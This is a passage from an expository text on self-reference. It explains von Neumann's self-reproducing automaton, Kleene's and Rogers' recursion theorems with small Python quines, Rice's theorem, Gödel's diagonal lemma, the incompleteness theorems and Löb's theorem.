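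Von Neumann devised his scheme before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. Cells also use the description in two ways. Enzymes copy DNA without regard to its meaning, and other machinery, including the ribosomes, uses it to make proteins. The ribosomes correspond roughly to $A$, the copying enzymes to $B$, the systems that regulate both to $C$, and the cell's other proteins to $D$. The biologist Sydney Brenner retells the scheme in an interview for Web of Stories. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quotes his argument that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger was wrong about the genetic "code script", which contains a description of the machinery that carries out the instructions, but not the machinery itself.

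Von Neumann compared his automaton with a gene that copies itself and also prompts the production of an enzyme. He noted that its mutations, much like natural ones, are either lethal or sterilising, or are inherited by offspring.

In other respects the comparison is loose. Von Neumann's tape specifies the state of every grid cell that the offspring will occupy. DNA mostly specifies proteins and when to make them, not a plan of the body, and much of the resulting structure comes from chemistry and from interactions between cells. A living cell also reproduces by growing and dividing, so each daughter inherits membranes and working ribosomes from the parent, whereas von Neumann's automaton assembles a complete offspring beside itself. The timing differs as well, since a cell may use a gene thousands of times between copyings. Some stretches of DNA also act without being translated, for example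 by binding proteins that switch genes on or off.

An RNA molecule can carry a sequence for copying and also fold into a shape that speeds up chemical reactions, without first being translated into protein. Many biologists think early life relied on such molecules. If they are right, the first replicators had more in common with the programs in the soups, whose bytes are both description and machine, than with von Neumann's automaton.

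## Kleene's second recursion theorem and Rogers' fixed-point theorem

A quine can carry any payload, and von Neumann's machine can carry any extra part $D$. Kleene's second recursion theorem generalizes both constructions. For any computable procedure that takes a program's code as input, there is a program that carries out that procedure on its own code.

In symbols, let $f(q, y)$ be any partial computable function of two inputs, the first of which stands for the code of a program. Then there is an index $e$ such that, for every $y$,

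$$\varphi_e(y) \simeq f(e, y).$$

The program $e$ takes only $y$ as input, so it has to compute its own code and use that code as $q$ in the procedure.

Simple choices of $f$ give programs from the section on quines. If $f(q, y) = q$, then $e$ is a quine that ignores its input. If $f(q, y)$ is the length of $q$, then $e$ outputs its own length. Jones describes a "mind-boggling" case, $f(q, y) = \varphi_y(q)$, in which $e$ takes a program as input and runs it on the text of $e$. But the result need not be useful. If $f(q, y) = \varphi_q(y)$, the equation becomes $\varphi_e(y) \simeq \varphi_e(y)$, which every program satisfies, and the program that Jones gets from the standard construction runs forever.

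The theorem lets a programmer write programs as if the language had an instruction for fetching the running program's code. The course notes *Recursion Theorem* call this imaginary instruction `GetSelf`. The programmer can then replace it with ordinary instructions. Moschovakis reports that the logician Leo Harrington often says "You need a number $\tilde z$? You got it!" when he begins a complicated construction.

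Kleene (1981) recalled that he first proved the theorem by mid-1935 in the lambda calculus, Alonzo Church's notation for defining functions, and called it "circular definition". When he needed it again for his 1938 paper on notations for infinite ordinal numbers, he found a proof "less than one line long". When some of his students asked how he had discovered it, he said he just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n theorem. Moschovakis suspects that Kleene's earlier work guided him. In 1951 Kleene used the theorem to study von Neumann's automata.

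### The proof in two steps

Suppose program number $i$ computes $f$. The obvious way to give this program its own code is to use the s-m-n theorem, which builds a fixed value into a program as its first input. Building in $i$ gives the program $s(i, i)$, which computes

$$\varphi_{s(i,i)}(y) \simeq f(i, y).$$

This is not quite right, because the program that runs is $s(i, i)$ but the code it works on is $i$, the text before the edit.

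The edit is mechanical, so a program can make it on the copy. The proof therefore begins by adding this edit to the program for $f$.

1. Write a program $p$ that takes $q$ and $y$, specialises $q$ to itself, and applies $f$ to the result: $\varphi_p(q, y) \simeq f(s(q, q), y)$.
2. Build the code of $p$ into $p$ as its first input: $e = s(p, p)$.

To check that $e$ does what the theorem requires, follow the definitions:

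$$\varphi_e(y) = \varphi_{s(p,p)}(y) \simeq \varphi_p(p, y) \simeq f(s(p, p), y) = f(e, y).$$

The first $\simeq$ is the s-m-n theorem, and the second is the definition of $p$.

When $e$ runs, it has the text of $p$ as data and specialises $p$ to that text, which gives $s(p, p)$. This is the text of $e$, because the programmer made $e$ by specialising $p$ in the same way. The construction is mechanical, so a single program can take the code for any $f$ and return a suitable $e$.

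### The same parts in a quine

The proof has the same structure as the three-line Python program that prints its own length:

```
s = 's = %r\nt = s %% s\nprint(len(t))'
t = s % s
print(len(t))
```

(The `s` in this program is a string, not the function $s$ of the s-m-n theorem.)

| In the proof | In the Python program |
|---|---|
| the text $p$, stored as data | the string in the first line |
| the edit $s(p, p)$, which rebuilds the whole text | `t = s % s` |
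| the procedure $f$ | `print(len(t))` |
| the finished program $e$ | all three lines |

One small difference is that the Python string marks the data's place with `%r`, while the specialiser makes room for it by removing an input from the list and adding an assignment.

*Recursion Theorem* builds the quine and the theorem from the same two Turing machines. Machine $B$ takes the code of any machine $M$ and outputs the code of a machine that writes down the code of $M$ and then runs $M$ on it. Machine $A$ writes down the code of $B$. The combined machine "$A$, then $B$" outputs its own code, so it is a quine. For the full theorem, let $T$ be a machine that computes $f$, and change $A$ so that it writes down the code of "$B$, then $T$". Then $B$ outputs the code of "$A$, then $B$, then $T$", and $T$ takes this as its first input.

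### A program that recognises its own text

Jones's example is a program that outputs 1 if its input is its own text and 0 if it is anything else. The procedure $f$ compares two texts:

```
read q, y
if y = q then write 1 else write 0
```

Step 1 of the proof adds a line that specialises `q` to itself. Here `spec` stands for the specialiser's instructions, which the real program contains in full.

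```
read q, y
q := spec(q, q)
if y = q then write 1 else write 0
```

Let $P$ be the text of these three lines. Step 2 specialises $P$ to $P$. The specialiser strikes `q` from the list of inputs and adds a line that sets `q` to a quotation of $P$, written `'P'` here to save space:

```
read y
q := 'P'
q := spec(q, q)
if y = q then write 1 else write 0
```

Let $E$ be the text of these four lines. $E$ first sets `q` to $P$. The third line then specialises $P$ to $P$ by removing `q` from the inputs, adding `q := 'P'` and keeping the other two lines, so `q` now holds the exact text of $E$. The last line compares `q` with the input. $E$ therefore halts on every input, and outputs 1 if the input is $E$ and 0 otherwise.

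A version that runs in Python needs only a new payload:

```
s = 's = %r\nt = s %% s\nprint(int(open(0).read() == t))'
t = s % s
print(int(open(0).read() == t))
```

Here `open(0).read()` reads the whole input. The program prints 1 when given its own file as input, provided the file has no line break at the end.

If someone adds a comment to the last line alone, the rebuilt text lacks that comment, as in an ordinary quine. The program then outputs 0 on its new text and 1 on the old one. It also outputs 0 on every other program that computes the same function.

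### Rogers' version

The logician Hartley Rogers Jr. popularised another form of the theorem in his 1967 textbook. Let $t$ be any program transformation, meaning a total computable function that takes the code of a program and returns the code of another. Then there is an index $e$ such that

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{t(e)}.$$

The programs $e$ and $t(e)$ compute the same function, so $e$ is a behavioural fixed point of $t$. However destructive $t$ is, it leaves the behaviour of some program unchanged, even if it deletes every second line or replaces every plus sign with a minus sign. Kavvos (2016), in *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion*, sums this up as "Every computable syntactic program transformation has a semantic fixed point."

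Rogers' theorem applies even to the transformation that makes every program add 1 to its output. A fixed point $e$ must satisfy $\varphi_e(y) \simeq \varphi_e(y) + 1$ for every input $y$. No number satisfies this equation, but a program that runs forever on every input is a fixed point because neither side has a value.

Each theorem follows from the other in a few lines. To get Rogers' theorem from Kleene's, let $f$ be the procedure "transform $q$ with $t$, then run the result on $y$". The universal machine makes this computable, and Kleene's theorem gives an $e$ with

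$$\varphi_e(y) \simeq f(e, y) \simeq \varphi_{t(e)}(y).$$

In other words, $e$ obtains its own code, transforms it and runs the transformed program.

For the opposite direction, take any $f(q, y)$ and let $i$ be the index of a program for it. The transformation $t(q) = s(i, q)$ builds $q$ into that program as its first input. It is total, because the specialiser always stops. Rogers' theorem gives an $e$ that computes the same function as $s(i, e)$, so

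$$\varphi_e(y) \simeq \varphi_{s(i,e)}(y) \simeq \varphi_i(e, y) \simeq f(e, y).$$

Rogers' theorem requires only that the programs $e$ and $s(i, e)$ compute the same function. The regress argument does not apply, because it rules out the equality $e = s(i, e)$, in which a program would quote the whole of itself.

### Programs that differ by one

Applying Rogers' theorem to the transformation $t(x) = x + 1$ gives a number $e$ such that programs $e$ and $e + 1$ compute the same function. The two programs have different texts because their numbers differ.

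The function that programs $e$ and $e + 1$ share may be trivial. In Turing's 1936 numbering, every machine's number ends in 7, the digit for the semicolon. Two consecutive numbers can't both end in 7, so at least one of $e$ and $e + 1$ encodes no machine. Logicians usually treat such a number as a program without output, so the only function that the two can share is the one that is undefined everywhere. For example, 8 and 9 share it because neither encodes a machine.

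Adding one to a program's number is unrelated to what the program computes. Kavvos discusses a similar transformation, which swaps each even number with the odd number after it. He finds it unclear what use such fixed points have beyond diagonal arguments and programs that inspect their own code.

### The first recursion theorem

Kleene's first recursion theorem, which he published in 1952, is about operations on functions rather than on code. For example, let $F$ be the operation that turns a function $h$ into the function with value 1 at 0 and $y \cdot h(y-1)$ at every larger $y$. Applying $F$ to the function that is undefined everywhere gives a function defined only at 0, where its value is 1. Each further application adds the value at the next number. In the limit this gives the factorial function, which $F$ leaves unchanged.

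The theorem guarantees that every computable operation of this kind has a least fixed point, one whose values every other fixed point shares, and that this fixed point is computable. The operation may use only the values of $h$, whereas in the second recursion theorem $f$ may use anything about the code $q$, including its length or whether it is even. Kleene emphasised this difference in 1981 and found it useful in applications.

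The second theorem can also give a program for the factorial function. Let $f(q, 0) = 1$ and $f(q, y) = y \cdot \varphi_q(y-1)$ for $y > 0$. The resulting program gets its own code and runs it on $y - 1$. Turing machines have no instruction for calling themselves, but this construction lets them compute any function that a programmer defines by recursion.

The second recursion theorem does not always give the least fixed point, though. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (Kavvos, 2017) describes an example due to Rogers. Let $n$ be a computable function that takes the code of any program transformation and returns one of its behavioural fixed points. The recursion theorem lets us write a transformation $m$ that has access to its own code. The transformation $m$ leaves every program unchanged except its own fixed point $n(m)$, which it replaces with a program that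 outputs 0 on every input.

Since $n(m)$ is a fixed point, it behaves like its replacement, so it also outputs 0 on every input. This means the transformation never changes what a program computes, and every function is a fixed point of it. The least fixed point is the function that is undefined on every input, but $n$ returns a program for the constant function 0.

According to Moschovakis, Kleene always called the second recursion theorem simply "the recursion theorem", and Rogers seems to have been the first to suggest the name "second". Moschovakis also proves a more general theorem that has the first and second recursion theorems as special cases. In the general theorem, a procedure may use the code of a program as well as the values of a function.

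### Halting and Rice's theorem

With self-access, the proof that no program can solve the halting problem becomes very short. Suppose $H(q, y)$ always stops and correctly reports whether program $q$ stops on input $y$. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that does the following:

```
read y
e := own code
if H(e, y) = "stops" then loop forever
else stop
```

If $H$ reports that this program stops on $y$, the program runs forever, and if $H$ reports that it runs forever, it stops. So $H$ is wrong about this program on every input $y$, whereas the earlier proof reached a contradiction only when the program's input was its own number.

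Rice's theorem extends the result to all non-trivial properties of behaviour. No program can decide from its code whether an arbitrary program has such a property. A property is about behaviour if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

To prove this, suppose that $D$ always stops and correctly reports whether a program has the property. Let $Y$ be a program that has it and $N$ a program that lacks it. Let $t$ be the transformation that returns $N$ if $D$ reports that its input has the property, and $Y$ otherwise. Because $D$ always stops, $t$ is total, so by Rogers' theorem some program $e$ computes the same function as $t(e)$. If $D$ reports that $e$ has the property, then $e$ behaves like $N$ and lacks it. If $D$ reports that $e$ lacks the property, then $e$ behaves like $Y$ and has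 it, so $D$ is wrong about $e$ in both cases.

The proof is constructive, so we can use the code of any proposed test to compute a specific program on which it fails. A test may still be right about most programs that people write, and it can avoid errors altogether if it sometimes gives no verdict.

Rice's theorem covers questions such as whether a program ever outputs 0 or stops on every input. It does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 1,000 characters. It also does not cover whether a program stops within 1,000 steps, which we can settle by running it for that long. The self-recognising program $E$ decides whether a text is $E$, but by Rice's theorem no program can decide whether a text computes the same function as $E$.

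*Recursion Theorem* also uses the length of a program's own text to prove that no program can list infinitely many minimal programs and no others. A program is minimal if no shorter program computes the same function. Suppose some program $L$ produces such a list. Let $R$ be a program that obtains its own code, goes through the list until it finds a program $M$ longer than $R$, and then behaves like $M$. Since the list is infinite, $R$ eventually finds one. But then $R$ is shorter than $M$ and computes the same function, so $M$ is not minimal, a contradiction.

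### What the theorem assumes

Moschovakis states the theorem for any programming language that has a program for every computable partial function and satisfies the s-m-n theorem. Most textbooks also require a universal machine, and call a numbering of programs acceptable if it meets all three conditions. Rogers proved that any two acceptable numberings can be translated into each other by a computable one-to-one correspondence, so the theorem does not depend on how one encodes programs.

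Jones points out that Kleene's proof does not use the universal machine. A program needs an interpreter to run its own code, as the factorial program does, but not to obtain that code. The proof can even work in a language that lacks most computable functions, as long as the language can express the specialiser and run it before $f$.

A good example is TINY, the small language without tests or loops in which Jones wrote his specialiser. It comes from Guillaume Bonfante and Benjamin Greenbaum, who worked on the theory of computer viruses. Every TINY program stops, so an interpreter for TINY cannot be written in TINY. But its specialiser is a TINY program, so TINY programs can obtain their own text.

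Rogers' theorem fails in TINY. One counterexample is the transformation that makes a program wrap its output in an extra pair of brackets. Every TINY program halts with a finite expression as output, and wrapping always changes a finite expression, so this transformation has no fixed point. In a language with an interpreter, the fixed point is a program that never stops.

Conversely, Rogers' fixed points can exist where Kleene's do not. Kavvos cites David Riccardi, who found numberings of all the partial computable functions with this property. Such numberings lack either an interpreter or a program that does the s-m-n edit, and Kavvos regards them as pathological.

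### What it costs a program to get its own text

If programs are strings, a program has to rebuild its text symbol by symbol, so the time grows with the length of the text. Jones measured this time in Moss's language of 1s and #s. With Moss's construction, which does not use the s-m-n theorem, a program with a small payload took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps to assemble its own text before it read its input. Kleene's construction took about twice as long.

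TINY avoids this overhead because it stores programs as nested lists and copies a list by pointing to it. The opening instructions of Jones's program set `q` to the stored text $P$ and specialise it to itself. They use no interpreter and consist of ten assignments containing twenty elementary list operations in total, however long the program is.

The copy also takes up little memory. The program contains its instructions twice, once as code and once inside the quotation of $P$, but both can point to the same place in memory. Printing the program writes out each shared part every time it occurs, so the printed text can be much larger than the program in memory.

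The constant-time bound applies only to getting the text. Comparing the text with an input, as $E$ does, can take as many steps as the text has symbols, and running it through an interpreter can take far more.

A program built by Kleene's construction assembles its own code even if it never uses it. For example, if $f(q, y) = y$, the program only needs to return its input, but it still assembles its code first. Bonfante removed this waste by adding a step to the specialiser that deletes instructions whose results the program never uses.

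In 1989, Jones and three colleagues instead added a constant, `*`, to a small programming language and made its value the text of the running program. This needed no construction, since an interpreter ran every program and already had its text. But all programs, including those that never used `*`, ran at the speed of interpreted code.

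## Gödel's diagonal lemma and sentences about themselves

In 1931, a few years before Kleene found his theorem, Gödel used the same construction to build a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when it has no proof from a given set of axioms. He used this sentence to show that those axioms leave some questions about whole numbers undecided. The general result behind it is the diagonal lemma. For any property that a formula of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that the number that encodes it has that property.

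### Sentences as numbers

The language of arithmetic has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, variables, and logical symbols such as "not" and "there is". It has no symbols for sentences or proofs. Gödel got around this by giving every formula a number, as Turing did for machines five years later.

One way to encode a formula as a number, called its Gödel number, is to give each symbol a number and use these numbers as exponents of successive primes. If 0 gets 1 and = gets 2, then the formula 0 = 0 has the Gödel number $2^1 \cdot 3^2 \cdot 5^1 = 90$. Factoring 90 gives back the exponents 1, 2, 1, and so the formula.

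In arithmetic, the numeral $\bar n$, written as 0 with $n$ copies of S in front, names the number $n$. The notation $\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner$ stands for the numeral of the Gödel number of $\varphi$, so it works like quotation marks. For example, let $E(x)$ be the formula $\exists y\,(y + y = x)$, which is true of the even numbers. Then $E(\ulcorner 0 = 0 \urcorner)$ is the true statement that 90, the Gödel number of 0 = 0, is even. Anyone who knows the coding can also read it as a statement about the sentence 0 = 0.

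### Representing a computable function

A theory is a set of axioms together with the rules of logic. In this section, $T$ is Peano arithmetic (PA), or PA with further axioms, as long as a program can recognise the axioms. PA has axioms for S, addition and multiplication, and for proof by induction. The notation $T \vdash \varphi$ means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.

A theory represents a function $f$ if there is a formula $F(u, v)$ such that, whenever $f(n) = m$,

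$$T \vdash \forall v\,\big(F(\bar n, v) \leftrightarrow v = \bar m\big).$$

In other words, for each particular input, $T$ proves what the output is and that there is no other. For example, the formula $v = u + u$ represents doubling. For the input 3, $T$ proves that $v = 3 + 3$ holds exactly when $v = 6$.

$T$ represents every total computable function. A finished run of a program is a finite list of steps, which a single number can encode. The formula $F(u, v)$ can therefore express that some number encodes a run that starts with $u$, follows the program's rules and ends with $v$. $T$ can prove this step by step for any particular run. These proofs don't need induction, so a much weaker theory, Raphael Robinson's system Q, also represents these functions.

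### The lemma and its proof

Let $\psi(z)$ be any formula with one free variable, which is an open slot for a number. The diagonal lemma states that there is a sentence $G$ such that

$$T \vdash G \leftrightarrow \psi(\ulcorner G \urcorner).$$

Substituting the number of $\psi(z)$ for $z$ in $\psi(z)$ gives a sentence about the formula $\psi(z)$, in which $z$ is still free, rather than about the completed sentence. The first attempt at the recursion theorem failed in the same way, and the same fix works here.

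Let $\mathrm{diag}$ be the function that takes the number $u$ of a formula with one free variable, replaces the variable with the numeral for $u$, and returns the number of the resulting sentence. This function is computable, so $T$ represents it with some formula $\mathrm{Diag}(u, v)$. The proof has two steps.

1. Let $A(u)$ be the formula $\exists v\,(\mathrm{Diag}(u, v) \wedge \psi(v))$, which expresses that $\mathrm{diag}(u)$ has the property $\psi$.
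2. Let $a$ be the number of $A(u)$, and let $G$ be the sentence $A(\bar a)$.

$G$ is the sentence $A(\bar a)$, so $\mathrm{diag}(a) = \ulcorner G \urcorner$ by definition. $T$ proves that $\ulcorner G \urcorner$ is the only $v$ for which $\mathrm{Diag}(\bar a, v)$ holds. $G$ is also the sentence $\exists v\,(\mathrm{Diag}(\bar a, v) \wedge \psi(v))$, so $T$ proves that $G$ is equivalent to $\psi(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$.

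*Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) points out that the proof does not assume any sentence before constructing it, because one writes $A$ first and then substitutes its number. Von Neumann gave a similar answer to the charge that his machine was circular.

| | Recursion theorem | Diagonal lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Given | a procedure $f(q, y)$ | a formula $\psi(z)$ |
| The edit | $s(q, q)$ builds the text of program $q$ into $q$ | $\mathrm{diag}(u)$ puts the number $u$ into formula number $u$ |
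| Edit first, then apply | $\varphi_p(q, y) \simeq f(s(q, q), y)$ | $A(u)$: $\mathrm{diag}(u)$ has the property $\psi$ |
| Use the result on itself | $e = s(p, p)$ | $G = A(\bar a)$ |
| Outcome | $\varphi_e(y) \simeq f(e, y)$ | $T \vdash G \leftrightarrow \psi(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$ |

Moschovakis derives a version of the lemma directly from Kleene's theorem. In his version, $T$ proves $G$ exactly when it proves $\psi(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$, but it need not prove that the two are equivalent. This is weaker than the usual lemma, but still enough for Gödel's first theorem.

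Gödel's 1931 paper contains only the instance of the lemma he needed, in which $\psi$ expresses unprovability. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap published the first general statement of the lemma in 1934, in *The Logical Syntax of Language*. He stated it in terms of truth rather than provability, and without the notion of a computable function, which logicians had not yet defined.

### Lawvere's common form

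In 1969, William Lawvere proved a theorem that covers many arguments of this kind. In *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, a reprint with a new commentary, Lawvere (2006) recalled that he had wanted to "demystify" Gödel's theorem and Alfred Tarski's theorem about truth. He worked in category theory, an abstract theory of mathematical structures, but the idea is easy to explain with ordinary sets.

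Let $A$ be a set whose members serve both as inputs and as names of functions. Let $g(a, x)$ be the result of applying the function named $x$ to the input $a$, where the results belong to a set $Y$. If every function from $A$ to $Y$ has a name, then every function $t$ from $Y$ to $Y$ has a fixed point. To prove this, consider the function

$$f(a) = t(g(a, a)).$$

The function $a \mapsto t(g(a, a))$ has a name, say $x$, so $g(a, x) = t(g(a, a))$ for every $a$. Taking $a = x$ gives $g(x, x) = t(g(x, x))$, so $g(x, x)$ is a fixed point of $t$.

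The contrapositive gives impossibility results, because if some $t$ has no fixed point, then some function has no name. For example, if $Y$ contains only "yes" and "no" and $t$ swaps them, the result is Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members. If $g$ is an interpreter and $t$ adds 1, then $f$ is the program $d$ from the proof that a language whose programs all stop cannot contain its own interpreter.

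The proof applies to the diagonal lemma because it needs a name only for $f$. Let $g(a, x)$ be the sentence formed by putting $\bar a$ into the slot of formula number $x$, and let $t$ turn any sentence $\sigma$ into $\psi(\ulcorner \sigma \urcorner)$. Then $f(a)$ is $\psi(\ulcorner g(a, a) \urcorner)$, which $T$ proves equivalent to $A(\bar a)$. The number of $A$ therefore names $f$ up to provable equivalence, and the fixed point is $G$.

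Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates Lawvere's scheme without category theory and applies it to paradoxes and to results about computation. The scheme explains why these proofs look alike, but each proof still has to show that $f$ has a name. For arithmetic, that means representing $\mathrm{diag}$, which takes most of the effort.

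### The Gödel sentence

A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it can have a Gödel number too. A program can check whether $y$ encodes a proof in $T$ of the sentence with Gödel number $x$. There is therefore a formula $\mathrm{Proof}(x, y)$ that $T$ proves for every pair of numbers that passes this check, and whose negation $T$ proves for every other pair. Let $\mathrm{Prov}(x)$ be the formula $\exists y\,\mathrm{Proof}(x, y)$, and write $\Box\varphi$ for $\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner)$, which expresses that $\varphi$ has a proof in $T$.

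Applying the diagonal lemma to "not provable" gives the Gödel sentence:

$$T \vdash G \leftrightarrow \neg\Box G.$$

The first incompleteness theorem has two halves with different assumptions.

**If $T$ is consistent, it does not prove $G$.** Suppose $T$ proves $G$, and let $n$ be the number of a proof of $G$. Then $T$ proves $\mathrm{Proof}(\ulcorner G \urcorner, \bar n)$ and therefore $\Box G$. But from $G$ it also proves $\neg\Box G$, so $T$ is inconsistent.

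**If $T$ is ω-consistent, it does not refute $G$.** A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also refuting this for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose $T$ refutes $G$. Then $T$ proves $\Box G$, which states that some number encodes a proof of $G$. An ω-consistent theory is consistent, so by the first half no such proof exists, and $T$ refutes $\mathrm{Proof}(\ulcorner G \urcorner, \bar n)$ for each particular $n$, which contradicts ω-consistency.

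In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency alone is enough for a different sentence. His sentence is equivalent to the claim that, for any proof of it, there is a smaller-numbered proof of its negation. A consistent $T$ can neither prove nor refute this sentence.

If $T$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, because $G$ is equivalent to its own unprovability and the first half shows that it is unprovable. Truth and provability in $T$ are therefore different properties. Replacing $\mathrm{Prov}$ with a formula for truth would give a version of the liar sentence, discussed in the next section.

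### Löb's theorem

In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that instead expresses its own provability is provable. Gödel's reasoning does not settle this. The sentence is true if it is provable and false if it is not, and neither case leads to an obvious contradiction.

Martin Löb answered the question in 1955 with a more general theorem: if $T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T \vdash \varphi$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" only for sentences $\varphi$ that it already proves.

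The proof uses three facts about provability.

- **L1.** If $T \vdash \varphi$, then $T \vdash \Box\varphi$. $T$ can check any actual proof.
- **L2.** $T \vdash \Box(\varphi \rightarrow \chi) \rightarrow (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box\chi)$. A proof of $\varphi \rightarrow \chi$ and a proof of $\varphi$ combine into a proof of $\chi$.
- **L3.** $T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box\Box\varphi$. This is L1 as a theorem of $T$ itself, and proving it takes some induction.

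Now suppose that $T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence $\lambda$ equivalent to "if $\lambda$ is provable, then $\varphi$". $T$ then proves each of the following lines.

| Line | $T$ proves | Because of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\lambda \leftrightarrow (\Box\lambda \rightarrow \varphi)$ | the diagonal lemma |
| 2 | $\Box\lambda \rightarrow \Box(\Box\lambda \rightarrow \varphi)$ | line 1, L1 and L2 |
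| 3 | $\Box\lambda \rightarrow \Box\Box\lambda$ | L3 |
| 4 | $\Box\lambda \rightarrow \Box\varphi$ | lines 2 and 3, L2 |
| 5 | $\Box\lambda \rightarrow \varphi$ | line 4 and the assumption |
| 6 | $\lambda$ | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | $\Box\lambda$ | line 6 and L1 |
| 8 | $\varphi$ | lines 5 and 7 |

The assumption comes in only at line 5, where it turns "$\varphi$ is provable" into $\varphi$.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. If $T$ proves $\eta \leftrightarrow \Box\eta$, then it proves $\Box\eta \rightarrow \eta$, and therefore $\eta$. Halbach and Visser report in *The Henkin Sentence* that Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's question, and that the journal's referee suggested the general theorem. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee. A later section describes programs that use Löb's theorem to cooperate with each other.

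### The second incompleteness theorem

Let $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ be the sentence $\neg\Box(0 = 1)$, which expresses that $T$ is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, if $T$ is consistent, then $T$ does not prove $\mathrm{Con}(T)$.

Löb's theorem gives a short proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose $T$ proves $\neg\Box(0 = 1)$. Then it also proves $\Box(0 = 1) \rightarrow 0 = 1$, because an implication with a false first part is true. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves $0 = 1$, so it is inconsistent. Gödel had remarked by 1933 that a system containing arithmetic cannot prove "if $p$ is provable, then $p$" for all $p$, since it would then prove its own consistency.

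The second incompleteness theorem also shows why the second half of the first theorem, that a theory cannot refute its Gödel sentence, needs more than consistency. Let $T'$ be PA with the extra axiom $\neg\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$. If PA is consistent, so is $T'$, because otherwise PA would prove $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$. Since $T'$ contains all the axioms of PA and proves that PA is inconsistent, it also proves that $T'$ is inconsistent. Anything follows from a contradiction, so $T'$ proves that its own Gödel sentence is provable in $T'$. But $T'$ also proves that this sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability in $T'$, so $T'$ refutes it.

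For standard provability, every sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is equivalent to $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, and every sentence equivalent to its own provability is equivalent to $0 = 0$. So in both cases there is an equivalent sentence without self-reference. In the 1970s, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved a general result in provability logic, which studies the laws that $\Box$ obeys. Any sentence that refers to itself only within claims about provability is equivalent to one that does not refer to itself. For example, the sentence $\lambda$ in Löb's proof is equivalent to $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$.

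### Is the sentence really about itself?

Gödel wrote that his sentence asserts its own unprovability. But the lemma gives only a provable equivalence, which is not enough for a sentence to be about itself. For example, $T$ proves both $0 = 0$ and "$0 = 0$ is provable", so it proves that they are equivalent, but $0 = 0$ is not about itself.

The sentence $G$ from the proof of the lemma has a better claim to being about itself. It contains the numeral of $A$ and a description of the edit that turns $A$ into $G$. Like Quine's sentence, it describes itself without quoting itself. As in the regress argument, $G$ can't contain the numeral of its own number under the prime-power coding, because a formula's number is always larger than any number whose numeral appears in it.

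A stricter test requires the sentence to have the form $\psi(t)$, where $t$ is an expression whose value is the number of $\psi(t)$ itself. Halbach's *Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (2021) calls this the Kreisel–Henkin criterion, because he suspects that Henkin and Georg Kreisel, who discussed the question in the 1950s, implicitly agreed on it. Gödel's construction meets the criterion if the language has a symbol $\mathrm{sub}(m, n)$ for the number of the sentence obtained by putting $\bar n$ into formula number $m$. Let $m$ be the number of $\psi(\mathrm{sub}(x, x))$, and let $t$ be $\mathrm{sub}(\bar m, \bar m)$. Then the value of $t$ is the number of $\psi(t)$. The lemma resembles Rogers' theorem, where two programs only behave alike, while the criterion is closer to Kleene's theorem, where a program computes its exact text.

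### The test case of Henkin's sentence

Even this criterion leaves some choices open. Halbach and Visser describe in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I* how the properties of a supposedly self-referential sentence depend on the coding, the formula that expresses the property, and the method used to obtain the fixed point.

**The formula.** In 1953, Kreisel replied to Henkin that the answer depended on how one expresses provability. He required only that $T$ prove the formula for exactly the numbers of its theorems. Henkin suggested a simple example, in which $t$ is an expression whose value is the number of the sentence

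$$t \neq t \wedge \mathrm{Prov}(t).$$

Define $\mathrm{Prov}'(x)$ as $x \neq t \wedge \mathrm{Prov}(x)$. It differs from $\mathrm{Prov}$ only for the sentence above. That sentence contradicts itself, so a consistent $T$ doesn't prove it, and $\mathrm{Prov}'$ excludes no provable sentence. $\mathrm{Prov}'$ therefore meets Kreisel's condition. But $\mathrm{Prov}'(t)$ is the sentence whose number is $t$, so it ascribes $\mathrm{Prov}'$ to itself, and $T$ refutes it.

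In a review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that the formulas in such examples express a different proposition from "$x$ is provable", even though they hold for the same sentences. Löb's conditions support his objection, since $\mathrm{Prov}'$ violates L2.

**The construction.** Kreisel's conclusion was also incomplete. If one applies the usual diagonal construction to $\mathrm{Prov}'$, the result is a different sentence that ascribes $\mathrm{Prov}'$ to itself, and $T$ proves it. Halbach illustrates the problem with two sentences:

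> (A) (A) is identical with (A).
>
> (B) (B) is identical with (A).

(A) is true and (B) is false, although each seems to ascribe to itself the property of being identical with (A). However, Visser found another formula that meets Kreisel's condition and for which the usual construction gives a refutable sentence instead of a provable one.

Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, start from a coding in which every Gödel number is even, so that $T$ refutes $\mathrm{Prov}(\bar m)$ for every odd $m$. They then choose an odd $m$ and change the coding so that $m$ is the number of $\mathrm{Prov}(\bar m)$. The sentence now ascribes provability to its own number, and $T$ refutes it. Grabmayr and Visser (2020), in *Self-reference Upfront*, study codings with self-reference built in, which Saul Kripke had already constructed for a seminar in 1982. They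 conclude that the choice of coding matters more for true self-reference in arithmetic than logicians usually believe.

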